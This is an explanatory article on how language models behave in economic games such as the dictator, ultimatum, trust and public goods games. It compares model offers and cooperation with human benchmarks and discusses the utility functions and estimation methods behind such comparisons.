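# Do language-model agents act selfishly or cooperatively in economic games? Persona prompts and the reliability of simulated preferences

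## Economic games, selfish and social preferences, and how a language model plays

Economic games are small decision problems, usually played for real money, in which each player's earnings depend on everyone's choices. Economists use them to measure selfishness, fairness and cooperation, because the rules fix what each option costs and who benefits from it. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have given these games to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The researchers want to know whether a model plays like *Homo economicus*, the agent of economic theory, in the narrow sense of one who maximises only its own payoff. Its choices may instead fit social preferences, which give weight to other people's payoffs, to equality or to reciprocity.

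Selfishness describes what a player wants and cooperation describes what a player does, so they are not opposites. A selfish player will cooperate as long as doing so gets others to cooperate later. A fair-minded player will often defect on someone she expects to defect, because she doesn't want to be exploited. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, such as the possible divisions of the money. A strategy is a plan for what to do in each situation the game can reach, and it depends on beliefs about the other players as well as on preferences. An observed choice is the one move recorded in the data. Experimenters see only choices, and quite different preferences can produce the same one.

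### Five games and what people do in them

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with a recipient who has no say. A selfish dictator keeps all of it. In Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, the average gift was 28.3 percent of the sum, and 64 percent of dictators gave something. The recipient cannot retaliate, so fear of retaliation cannot explain a gift, and this makes the game the closest thing to a direct measure of preferences. In some versions, the dictator chooses between two fixed divisions instead of naming an amount.

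In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a share to a responder, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 percent on average and responders rejected 16 percent of offers. Rejections are concentrated among low offers. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, summarise the human evidence as showing that people often reject offers below 20 percent. People offer more in this game than they give in the dictator game, which suggests that a good part of the proposer's apparent generosity is caution about being rejected.

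Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. They gave each player $10. The trustor could send any part of her money to the trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee could return any amount. A selfish trustee returns nothing, and a selfish trustor who foresees this sends nothing. Yet 30 of the 32 trustors sent money, $5.16 on average, as Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021) recounts. That sample was small, but Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. They found that the amount sent depends on details of the design, including whether the counterpart is simulated. This matters for experiments with language models, where the other player often exists only as text.

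Public goods games extend the problem to a group. Each member receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pot, and every dollar in the pot earns a fixed return for each member, whether or not they contributed. With four members and a return of 40 cents each, contributing a dollar costs the contributor a net 60 cents and earns the group $1.60. The selfish choice is to contribute nothing, but the group does best if everyone contributes everything. People typically start by contributing 40 to 60 percent of their endowment, then contribute less in later rounds. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, found that 73 percent of participants across a range of such experiments contributed nothing in the last round. Yet when Fehr and Simon Gächter let participants pay to punish one another, roughly 80 percent contributed everything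 in the last round. Selfish players would not pay to punish, so they would contribute nothing in either version. The same participants had played both versions, so anyone who saw only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about them.

The prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game for two players who must contribute all or nothing. Suppose each has 10 and every unit in the pot returns 0.7 to both. Then the payoffs (own payoff first) are:

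| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 14, 14 | 7, 17 |
| Defect | 17, 7 | 10, 10 |

A selfish player who plays once defects, because defecting earns 17 instead of 14 if the other player cooperates and 10 instead of 7 if the other player defects. Human cooperation rates vary with the payoffs and the order of play, so no single rate can serve as a benchmark for this game. In public goods experiments by Mark Isaac and James Walker, free-riding was substantially more common when the return on the pot was 0.3 than when it was 0.75. Fehr and Schmidt also cite two experiments in which players moved one after the other. First movers cooperated much more often than players who choose simultaneously, and second movers frequently cooperated in return. A model's cooperation rate therefore means little unless it is compared with the choices of people who faced the same payoffs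 and order of play.

### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

Suppose two selfish players play this dilemma ten times, and both know there will be exactly ten rounds. In round ten, cooperating can't bring any later benefit, so both defect, whatever has happened before. Both can work this out in round nine, and since nothing they do then can change round ten, they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same argument applies to round eight and every earlier round. Economists call this reasoning, from the last decision back to the first, backward induction. The two players therefore defect in every round and get 10 a round, when they could have had 14 by cooperating.

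The argument requires both players to be selfish, to know that the other is selfish and reasons correctly, and to know that the other knows this too. If a selfish player thinks she may be facing a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates only as long as others do, it can be in her interest to cooperate early on and defect near the end.

An uncertain ending also changes the result. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the partner cooperates until the first defection, then always defects. Steady cooperation then earns an expected total of 14/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 17 in the current round and 10 in each later one, for an expected total of 17 + 10δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation earns at least as much when δ is 3/7 or more, so a player with no concern for the partner will cooperate if the chance of another round is better than about 43 percent. Telling a model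 how many rounds remain therefore changes the problem it faces.

Backward induction does not itself assume selfishness, and its predictions depend on the utilities assigned to the game's final outcomes. It predicts selfish play in the ultimatum and trust games only because the last mover is assumed to care about nothing except money. In *Distribution*, Collins works through an investment game in which the last mover, Marco, gets a utility of 15 from returning a dividend and 7.5 from not returning it, so he returns it. Linda, who moves first, foresees this and invests, which gives her a utility of 15 rather than 3.33.

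### Two utility functions and one choice

Economists write such preferences down as utility functions, formulas that turn a division of money into a number that the player tries to make as large as possible. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the standard one for inequality aversion, a willingness to give up some payoff to reduce the gap between oneself and another player. For two players, with x the player's own payoff and y the other's, it is:

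U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The parameter α measures how much a player dislikes being behind, and β how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead (β ≤ α) and that β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. At β = 1, she would throw a dollar away to reduce her lead, which they find implausible.

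The function explains why a player with social preferences can defect and a selfish player can cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player with α = 1 and β = 0.5 is a conditional cooperator. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is worth 14 to her and defecting is worth 17 − 0.5 × 10 = 12, so she cooperates. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 7 − 10 = −3 and defecting is worth 10, so she defects, just as a purely selfish player would. If a selfish player moves first against her, she matches his move, so he cooperates out of self-interest because that earns him 14 instead of 10.

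Something similar happens in the ultimatum game, where a responder with parameter α rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). From the pattern of rejections in experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assume that about 30 percent of people accept anything, 30 percent want at least a quarter, 30 percent want at least a third, and 10 percent want at least four ninths. If a selfish proposer offers a quarter, he keeps three quarters with probability 0.6, for an expected 0.45 of the sum. If he offers a third, he keeps two thirds with probability 0.9, for an expected 0.60. If he offers four ninths, everyone accepts, but he keeps only 0.56. He therefore offers a third even though he doesn't care about fairness.

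Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, published a more general function in 2002:

U = (1 − w) · x + w · y

Here w is the weight on the other player's payoff. It equals ρ when the player is ahead and σ when she is behind, and it falls by θ if the other player has misbehaved. A selfish player has ρ = σ = 0, and a player who cares only about the total payoff (efficiency) has ρ = σ = 1/2. An inequality-averse player has a positive ρ and a negative σ; the Fehr–Schmidt function is the case where ρ = β and σ = −α. Charness and Rabin favour social-welfare preferences, in which both weights are positive and ρ is larger. A player with these preferences wants everyone to have more, especially whoever has least.

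One of their own games shows how the functions work. The dictator either takes 600 and leaves the other player 300, or takes 500 and leaves the other player 700. A selfish dictator picks 600/300 because 600 is more than 500. An efficient one picks 500/700 because the total is 1,200 instead of 900. In the general function, 600/300 is worth 600 − 300ρ and 500/700 is worth 500 + 200σ, so the dictator gives up 100 to choose 500/700 whenever 3ρ + 2σ is greater than 1.

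Within the limits Fehr and Schmidt set, an inequality-averse dictator always picks 600/300 over 500/700. Their function values 600/300 at 600 − 300β and 500/700 at 500 − 200α, where β is how much she minds being ahead and α is how much she minds being behind. She therefore picks 500/700 only if 3β − 2α exceeds 1. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, so 3β − 2α can be no larger than β, which they hold below 1. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, the values are 480 and 380, and she keeps the 600. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 they are 360 and 460, and she would take the 500, but these parameters fall outside the limits because α is smaller than β.

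A dictator who looked only at the size of the gap would do the opposite, since a gap of 200 is smaller than one of 300. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) apply this gap rule in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* to judge whether a model instructed to care only about fairness has followed its instruction. Two researchers testing for "inequality aversion" could therefore disagree about whether the same answer shows it.

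When Charness and Rabin gave this choice to 36 students in Barcelona, 67 percent took 600/300 and 33 percent took 500/700. The third who gave up money may have wanted a larger total or a smaller gap between the players. To separate these motives, another of their games has the dictator choose between 400 each and a division that gives her 375 and the other player 750. The unequal division is more efficient because its total is larger, but an inequality-averse player would reject it. About half of the participants chose the unequal division.

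In the study's seven two-player dictator games, 97 percent of choices were consistent with social-welfare preferences, 75 percent with inequality aversion and 68 percent with self-interest. A theory that allows more choices will fit more of them, so it is fairer to count only the cases where a theory allowed a single choice. By that measure, social-welfare preferences were right 87 percent of the time, self-interest 64 percent and inequality aversion 46 percent. Charness and Rabin note that their selection of games affects these figures and that they have not disproved inequality aversion, which may well describe some people.

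Average weights can also misdescribe the majority of a mixed population. Fitting their function to all the second movers' and dictators' choices at once, without reciprocity, gives ρ of about 0.42 and σ of about −0.01. A player with exactly those weights would value 600/300 at 473 and 500/700 at 497, and so would lean towards giving up the 100, but two thirds of the real students kept it. The same problem can arise when someone compares a single α and β for a language model with a single α and β for humanity.

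### How a language model plays

To run one of these games with a model, the experimenter describes it in a prompt, the text that the model receives. The prompt sets out the rules, the model's role, the options with their payoffs, and the form the answer should take. If the experimenter wants the model to play as somebody in particular, they put a persona prompt before the game. This may describe a person's traits or background, or it may state a motive, such as "You only care about your own payoff", which Horton and colleagues use as a persona. A model's default behaviour is what it chooses without a persona.

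The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a score to every possible next token. The software converts these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose only "Left" and "Right" are possible and "Left" scores one point higher. The model outputs "Left" 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent of the time at 0.5, and the share approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero. The formula has the same form as the one Charness and Rabin fitted to their students' choices, in which people usually, though not always, pick the option with the higher utility. But a token's score measures how well it continues the text, and need not rise with anyone's payoff.

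Because each answer is drawn at random, a single answer shows little, so researchers repeat the question. Horton and colleagues had each persona play each dictator game 100 times at a temperature of 1. Polachek and colleagues queried each of ten models 150 times per condition at its default temperature. If a model answers "Left" 70 times in 100, its probability of answering "Left" to that prompt is about 0.7, give or take nine percentage points. Unlike answers from a hundred people, these all come from one system given one prompt. Collecting more of them makes the estimate for that prompt more precise but doesn't show how the model would answer a reworded one.

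A model keeps no memory from one query to the next, so in a repeated game the experimenter must write the earlier moves into each prompt, or the model will play every round as if it were the first. Horton and colleagues use this lack of memory in a different experiment, on choices about safety budgets, to give the same simulated person every version of a question without revealing the manipulation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the model can reciprocate only if the prompt includes the record of play, and the wording of that record becomes part of the experiment.

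Finally, researchers have to extract the model's choice from its text. Polachek and colleagues told their models to return only a number, but some models occasionally strayed so far from this format that the researchers had to exclude those decisions. A reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, also writes out its deliberation, which may mention fairness or the risk of rejection. Researchers can study this text too, but it does not establish which preference, if any, lies behind the choice.

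Nearly all of this work involves no real money. Charness and Rabin's students knew that one or two of their decisions would determine how much they were paid. For a model, a payoff is a number in the prompt that it cannot spend, attached to the player whose role it has been given. A "selfish" choice by a model is an answer that assigns the larger number to its own role. People also respond differently to real and imagined money. When Charness and Rabin asked some Barcelona students how they would behave in hypothetical games, some of the answers suggested more inequality aversion than the paid games did. Human results from paid games are therefore not quite comparable with results from models.

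Economists can still use revealed preference, which infers a utility function from choices if they are consistent enough. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) do this for a set of models, while stating that the models "don't actually want anything". They interpret a fitted α or β as a summary of how a model responds to payoffs and context. Horton and colleagues instead treat the model as a stand-in for people, a *Homo silicus*, and study its choices for what they may suggest about human ones.

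After a language model's initial training on text, developers post-train it to follow instructions and behave as an assistant, rewarding answers that people like. Cook and colleagues point out that a model may therefore pass up a better payoff to give an answer that looks fair, honest or helpful. An even split in the dictator game could then come from a stable weight on the other player's payoff, or from a habit of giving agreeable answers that has little to do with payoffs. A single game cannot distinguish these explanations, but changing the rules may help. For the related purpose of testing strategic reasoning, Polachek and colleagues had the same models play both the dictator and ultimatum games. A player who wants money and foresees rejection should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, as in the dictator game, where they cannot.

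## How models divide money when given no persona

Without a persona, most language models tested as the dictator give away close to half of the money, compared with the human average of 28 percent. A few give nothing, and some switch from giving nothing to giving half when the prompt changes their role.

### Ten open models and two simple games

Cook and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Eight are small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The other two, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Maverick, have about 109 and 400 billion. The study leaves out GPT-4 and Claude because their developers do not release the parameters.

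In their unusual version of the dictator game, Player A offers Player B a share of the pot. If B accepts, they divide it that way, and if B rejects, A keeps everything. A selfish Player A therefore offers zero, whatever she expects B to do. As a check, the models also played a "pie game", in which A divides the pot into two accounts and B chooses which to take. B will take the larger one, so a selfish Player A makes them equal, just as a fair-minded one would. In the pie game, all eight small models averaged within about ten percentage points of half.

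The dictator game came in three versions. In one, the model divides a pot with the user. In another, the prompt describes Players A and B and then tells the model that it is Player A. In the third, the model advises Player A. Each model answered 120 times, with pots of different sizes, and the size made almost no difference. These are the average offers implied by the study's regressions, as a percentage of the pot, when the prompt did not ask for a rationale:

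| Model | Advises Player A | Divides with the user | Plays as Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |

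### Advising and playing

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models advise Player A to give away almost nothing, but give away about half when they play as Player A themselves. They may be more careful with a client's money than with their own, but the low offers may also come from the stated goal, because only the adviser's prompt says that Player A wants "the highest possible number of points".

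Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, make a cleaner comparison, although they use the ultimatum game. Their prompts state no goal. Either the model has $10 to split with someone else, or a user has the $10 and asks the model how much to propose. With $10 at stake and another AI as the responder, their regression estimates that Llama 3.3 70B offers 92 percent when it plays for itself and 20 percent when it advises. Three of the other five models also offered less as advisers, by 5 to 13 percentage points on average, and two showed no clear change. The role alone can therefore change offers a great deal, but it had much less effect in most of these models. Measuring how much of Scout's shift comes from the role would require giving the goal to the player and withholding it from the adviser.

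Llama 3.3 70B's shift fits an assistant trained to be useful to its user, which has a reason to protect the user's money but not its own. A player that values its own payoff should shift the other way, keeping more when the money is its own. A preference for equality doesn't seem to explain the shift either, since a 92–8 split is about as unequal as an 8–92 split.

### What the inequality-aversion estimates measure

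Cook and colleagues conclude that nearly all their models are more averse to inequality than people are. They base this on estimates of the two parameters in the Fehr–Schmidt function, often called envy (the dislike of being behind) and guilt (the dislike of being ahead). They reverse the usual symbols, using α for guilt and β for envy, so here g will stand for guilt and e for envy.

The estimation begins by setting the pot to 1. An offer of p leaves Player A with 1 − p. She is ahead by 1 − 2p if p is below one half, and behind by 2p − 1 if it is above. The value of the offer to her is:

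v(p) = (1 − p) − g · max(1 − 2p, 0) − e · max(2p − 1, 0)

The next step allows for random variation. The probability of each offer is proportional to exp(v(p)/λ), where λ does the same job as temperature in the formula for choosing tokens: the larger it is, the more often Player A makes an offer that is not her best. The researchers round offers to tenths of the pot and look for the values of g, e and λ that make the observed offers most probable. They publish the results as natural logarithms, so OLMo 2's printed guilt of 1.303 stands for e^1.303, or 3.68 (here e is the base of natural logarithms). In plain numbers, the estimates are:

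| Model | Guilt | Envy | Noise (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |

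Gemma 3 has no estimates because its offers were always zero.

Cook and colleagues take their human benchmark from Nunnari and Pozzi's *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates* (2022), which pooled 85 estimates from 26 articles. It found an average envy (α in Fehr and Schmidt's notation) of 0.426 and an average guilt (β) of 0.290. The logarithms of these are −0.85 and −1.24. Cook and colleagues print −0.86 for α and −0.71 for β, so they appear to have compared human envy with the models' guilt. The −0.71 corresponds to 0.49, which matches neither average. It also doesn't match the averages in a later version, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (2022), which used 289 estimates and found 0.467 for envy and 0.331 for guilt.

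The contrast between models and humans is larger when their guilt parameters are compared directly. Eight of the nine models have a guilt parameter between 1.48 and 3.68, while the human average is about 0.3 and the highest human estimate that Nunnari and Pozzi collected is 0.80. All eight values are also above Fehr and Schmidt's limit of 1.

The dictator game can't support numbers that large, though. Suppose there is no noise and Player A is offering less than half. If she raises her offer by one cent, she loses a cent and her lead shrinks by two cents, which is worth 2g cents to her. If g is above 0.5, she gains from each extra cent until the split is equal. After that, each extra cent would cost her money and put her behind, so she stops. A player with g below 0.5 offers nothing. Players with g = 0.51 and g = 3.68 both offer exactly half, so an equal split shows only that g is at least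 0.5.

The estimates above 0.5 therefore come from how offers scatter around one half, which also depends on λ. Compared with an equal split, an offer below half is worse by (2g − 1)(½ − p), and an offer above half is worse by (2e + 1)(p − ½). The probability formula divides these differences by λ, so the predictions depend only on (2g − 1)/λ and (2e + 1)/λ, and these two quantities cannot determine g, e and λ separately. For Phi 4, the published guilt of 1.48, envy of 1.82 and λ of 0.31 predict the same offers, apart from rounding, as a guilt of 0.75, an envy of 0.08 and a λ of 0.08. A guilt of 0.75 is within the range of human estimates.

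The claim that models are more inequality-averse than people holds in a weak form. Most of these models choose a near-equal split far more regularly than people do, which puts their guilt (g) above 0.5, while the human average is below 0.5. How far above is unknown, and the published values can't be used to rank the models. Measuring it would require choices in which equality costs Player A more. She would give up a dollar only if g were above 0.8 when the recipient got 25 cents of it, and only if g were above 1 when the recipient got nothing.

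### Ultimatum offers from one rupee to nearly everything

Araujo and Uhlig gave the ultimatum game to six models, with stakes from $10 to $10,000 and with humans or AIs in each role, and asked for about 50 answers per combination. They also asked for the smallest share a responder should accept. The averages over all conditions, in percent, were:

| Model | Offer | Minimum acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
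| GPT-5 mini | 7.5 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33.1 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1 | 10.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9 | 36.3 |

The paper sorts the answers into three modes. In "Spock mode" a model maximises its payoff, in "human mode" it offers about 40 percent, as people do, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. The modes describe answers more than models, since the same model can move between them. Llama 3.3 70B's average offer of 44 percent looks the most human in the table, but only because its very high offers as a player are averaged with its low ones as an adviser. Gemma 3 gives nothing in the dictator game. In a $10 ultimatum game it offers about half when both players are AIs, but only about 11 percent when the responder is human, so caution about rejection doesn't seem to explain the larger offer.

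The altruistic offers are the hardest to explain. Inequality aversion can't produce them, because a proposer who gives more than half ends up with less than an even split would provide and less than the responder gets. The models' rationales suggest fear of rejection instead. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give an AI $9 to be sure of getting something. In a revised abstract, Araujo and Uhlig go further and write that the altruistic offers "actually reflect acceptance risk". That may describe the models' stated reasoning, but offering more than half makes little strategic sense, because every responder in the Fehr–Schmidt account already accepts half. Llama 3.3 70B would itself accept about 10 percent. The working paper also warns that a rationale does not reliably show what produced an offer, and some of these rationales contain plain errors, such as calling the game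 zero-sum.

Each tenfold increase in the stakes lowered offers from four of the six models by 5 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5 mini's offers did not change, and Gemma 3's rose. Cook and colleagues found that pot size had no effect in the dictator game and took this as a sign of consistent preferences, but a model that looks consistent in one game may not be consistent in another.

Polachek and colleagues tested the effect of stakes on larger commercial models, using the instructions from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India. The original stakes ran from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and the new study added 200,000. The prompts begin by telling the model to answer "as if you are human", so they are not quite persona-free. They also explain that a proposer facing a money-maximising responder earns most by offering as little as possible. The villagers, who had read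 the same explanation, offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual human figure.

Among the newer models, GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37 percent and Claude Opus 4.1 20 percent. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 4 percent, and its most common offer was a single rupee. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, which offered 2 percent on average, lowered its percentage steadily as the stakes rose. Telling a model that it already had 493 rupees lowered offers in nine of the ten models, but wealth had no significant effect on the villagers' offers.

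The comparison between games is more informative than the averages. Five models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1, offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game (GPT-3.5 Turbo did so except at the highest stake). The other five, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, offered less. This second pattern is hard to explain by a stable preference, because even a generous proposer has no reason to offer less when the other player can refuse. However, the prompt may have lowered some offers, since only the ultimatum version included a long argument that the responder should accept any positive amount.

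None of this work includes the strongest current models. Polachek and colleagues' newest models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The most recent study, *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026), repeated the Chicago design in June 2026 with the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two Gemini models. All five offered between 30 and 47 percent on average, without the extremes seen in smaller models. They offered 4 to 25 points more to humans than to AIs, and they set a higher minimum when they acted for a human. If the extremes occur mainly in small models, results from a 3-billion-parameter Llama are a poor guide to the assistants most people use.

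### Trust without a persona

Trust games are more complicated because how much a player should send depends on how much she expects to get back. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play the game between November 2023 and January 2024, so their results describe versions of these products that no longer exist. Both players started with 12 points. The sender could send 0, 4, 8 or 12, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the receiver could return any amount up to her new total.

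None of the three models played selfishly. In the single-round game they sent roughly what people sent, but they differed more from people in what they returned and in multi-round games. ChatGPT-4 sent and returned more than the human players, who were 82 women from an experiment on testosterone. That is a narrow basis for comparison. In multi-round games, the models' reactions to their partner's earlier moves looked random rather than stable.

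The set-up also removed most of the risk in the trust game. Each chatbot played both sender and receiver, producing 30 one-round games in response to a single request, so the sender faced no stranger who might keep the money. Before the games, the researchers quizzed the chatbots on the rules and corrected wrong answers with worked examples, which stayed in the conversation and could have influenced later play.

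A more recent experiment suggests that a model that is generous in one game may not be trusting in another. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4 percent as a dictator but sent only 16.4 percent as the investor in a trust game. The two results are compatible if the model dislikes inequality, because the money sent is tripled and the other player soon ends up with more. The results would also fit if "half" were simply the familiar answer to a question about dividing money.

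### Preference, assistant training or recall

That last possibility deserves attention because the games are famous and models have been trained on text about them. When Cook and colleagues asked for rationales, Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent on the ground that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but in the game Phi 4 was playing, rejection would have given it the whole pot. Gemma 3 made the same mistake when it defended a minimal offer on the ground that the other player would probably accept it as better than nothing. Both models seem to have recognised a bargaining experiment and applied reasoning from the ultimatum game, the best-known one, though they reached opposite conclusions.

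If the models were recalling human results from the dictator game, they would give around 28 percent. An offer near half is closer to the most common offer in the ultimatum game, or to the everyday norm that a fair split is equal. The models could therefore be recalling a norm, which is hard to distinguish from preferring to follow it.

Researchers most often explain these results by assistant training, but they have tested that explanation least. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that it made some models too generous, while Gu credits it with moving models towards human norms and away from such extremes. The same cause can't explain both results without some account of how the training differed. Gemma 3 has also been through post-training, yet it gives nothing as a dictator. None of these studies compares the same model before and after post-training, using the same prompts, which would be the obvious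 test.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to examining what happens inside a model when it chooses how much to give. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often have a recognisable meaning. By comparing Llama's activity under prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish", they found the features that separated the two. When they strengthened this pattern under a neutral prompt, the model's dictator offers moved towards half, and when they weakened it, the offers moved towards zero.

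The same intervention also changed the model's behaviour in games it had not been built for. Applied in one direction, it raised the trust-game investment from 16.4 to 43.2 percent; applied in the other, it cut the investment to 2.8 percent. It also shifted contributions to a public good, but barely affected responses to three numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing. This counts against the idea that the model has a separate memorised answer for each game. The experiment shows that these features can change the offer, but not that they produce the usual 46 percent.

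In this one small model, the generous pattern looks more like a general idea of an even split than concern for the other player, despite the word "altruism" in the study's title. Strengthening the pattern made the model demand a larger minimum share as a responder. A generous responder should accept less, since rejecting an offer also hurts the proposer, whereas a rule in favour of equal division would raise both offers and demands. The words that the features promote also fit an equal-division rule, as they include "split" and "equal" at one end and "zero" and "minimal" at the other.

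Disguising the game is another way to test whether a model is recalling it. When Cook and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, offers generally fell towards zero. But the disguise changes more than how recognisable the game is, because people don't expect traders to split their money with the other side. A model that really prefers fairness among people who share a windfall might also offer less in a trade.

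## How models play social dilemmas, and what reasoning changes

A model that gives away half of a windfall may still retaliate against a partner who cheated it. One-shot division games can't show this because the other player does nothing the model could respond to. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can retaliate against a defection and later forgive it. In a public goods game, a player can free-ride on the others' contributions or, in some versions, pay to punish those who do. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each player earns more by defecting, but everyone earns more if all cooperate than if all defect.

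### One public goods round in numbers

Suppose seven players each receive 20 tokens. The experimenter multiplies everything they contribute by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the seven. A player who contributes c tokens to a total of C then ends the round with:

20 − c + 1.6 × C/7

Each token she contributes brings her back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, so she loses 0.77 while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

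| | Free-rider's payoff | Each contributor's payoff | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven contribute 20 | – | 32.0 | 224 |
| Six contribute 20, one keeps everything | 47.4 | 27.4 | 212 |
| Nobody contributes | 20.0 | – | 140 |

The lone free-rider gains 15.4 tokens by keeping her endowment. The other six lose 4.6 each, or 27.4 in total, so the group is 12 tokens poorer. Each player earns more by free-riding whatever the others do, but if all seven free-ride, each ends with 20 tokens instead of 32.

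### GPT-4 and the partner who defected once

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had five models play ten-round games with one another and with simple scripted partners. The models were Claude 2, Llama 2, GPT-4 and two of GPT-4's predecessors, so the results describe an older generation of models. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earned 8 points a round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other 0. The prompt included the number of rounds.

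One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round, scored nothing, and defected in every round after that. It finished with 90 points, whereas cooperating throughout would have given it 72. The partner finished with 10 points instead of 82.

Akata and colleagues describe GPT-4 as "particularly unforgiving and selfish", but their results fit "unforgiving" better than "selfish". When its partner cooperated in every round, GPT-4 did too, earning 80 points when it could have earned 100 by defecting throughout. It also cooperated in every round with another copy of itself. GPT-4 cooperated until its partner first defected and then defected for good, a strategy game theorists call grim trigger. It didn't switch to defecting in the last round, when even a patient selfish player would.

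In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points, the most possible against such a partner. But a player who holds a grudge might respond to an announced defection the same way.

GPT-4 became forgiving when told that other players sometimes make mistakes, and people respond the same way. Relabelling the options, changing the currency, and adding a cover story or an explicit goal did not have this effect. Unlike GPT-4, Llama 2 and the oldest GPT model cooperated in every round, even with a partner who always defected, while Claude 2 defected in at least 80 percent of rounds against every partner.

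Finally, 195 people played against GPT-4. For some of them, the researchers had the model predict the person's move before choosing its own. This slightly increased the number of rounds in which both sides cooperated, so extra reasoning does not always reduce cooperation.

### A choice between groups with and without sanctions

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. Seven copies of a model played the public goods game described above for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent chose one of two groups and then decided how much to contribute to that group's pot. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish each other, while the other group had no sanctions. A reward cost one token and gave the recipient one, and a punishment cost one token and took three from the recipient. Each agent had another 20 tokens for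 this stage and kept whatever it did not spend.

The researchers counted an agent as a free-rider in any round in which it contributed five tokens or fewer. These are their results from early 2025:

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riders (%) | Chose the group with sanctions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0 | 98 |
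| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0 | 98 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30 | 70 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0 | 100 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7 | 43 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51 | 48 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69 | 28 |

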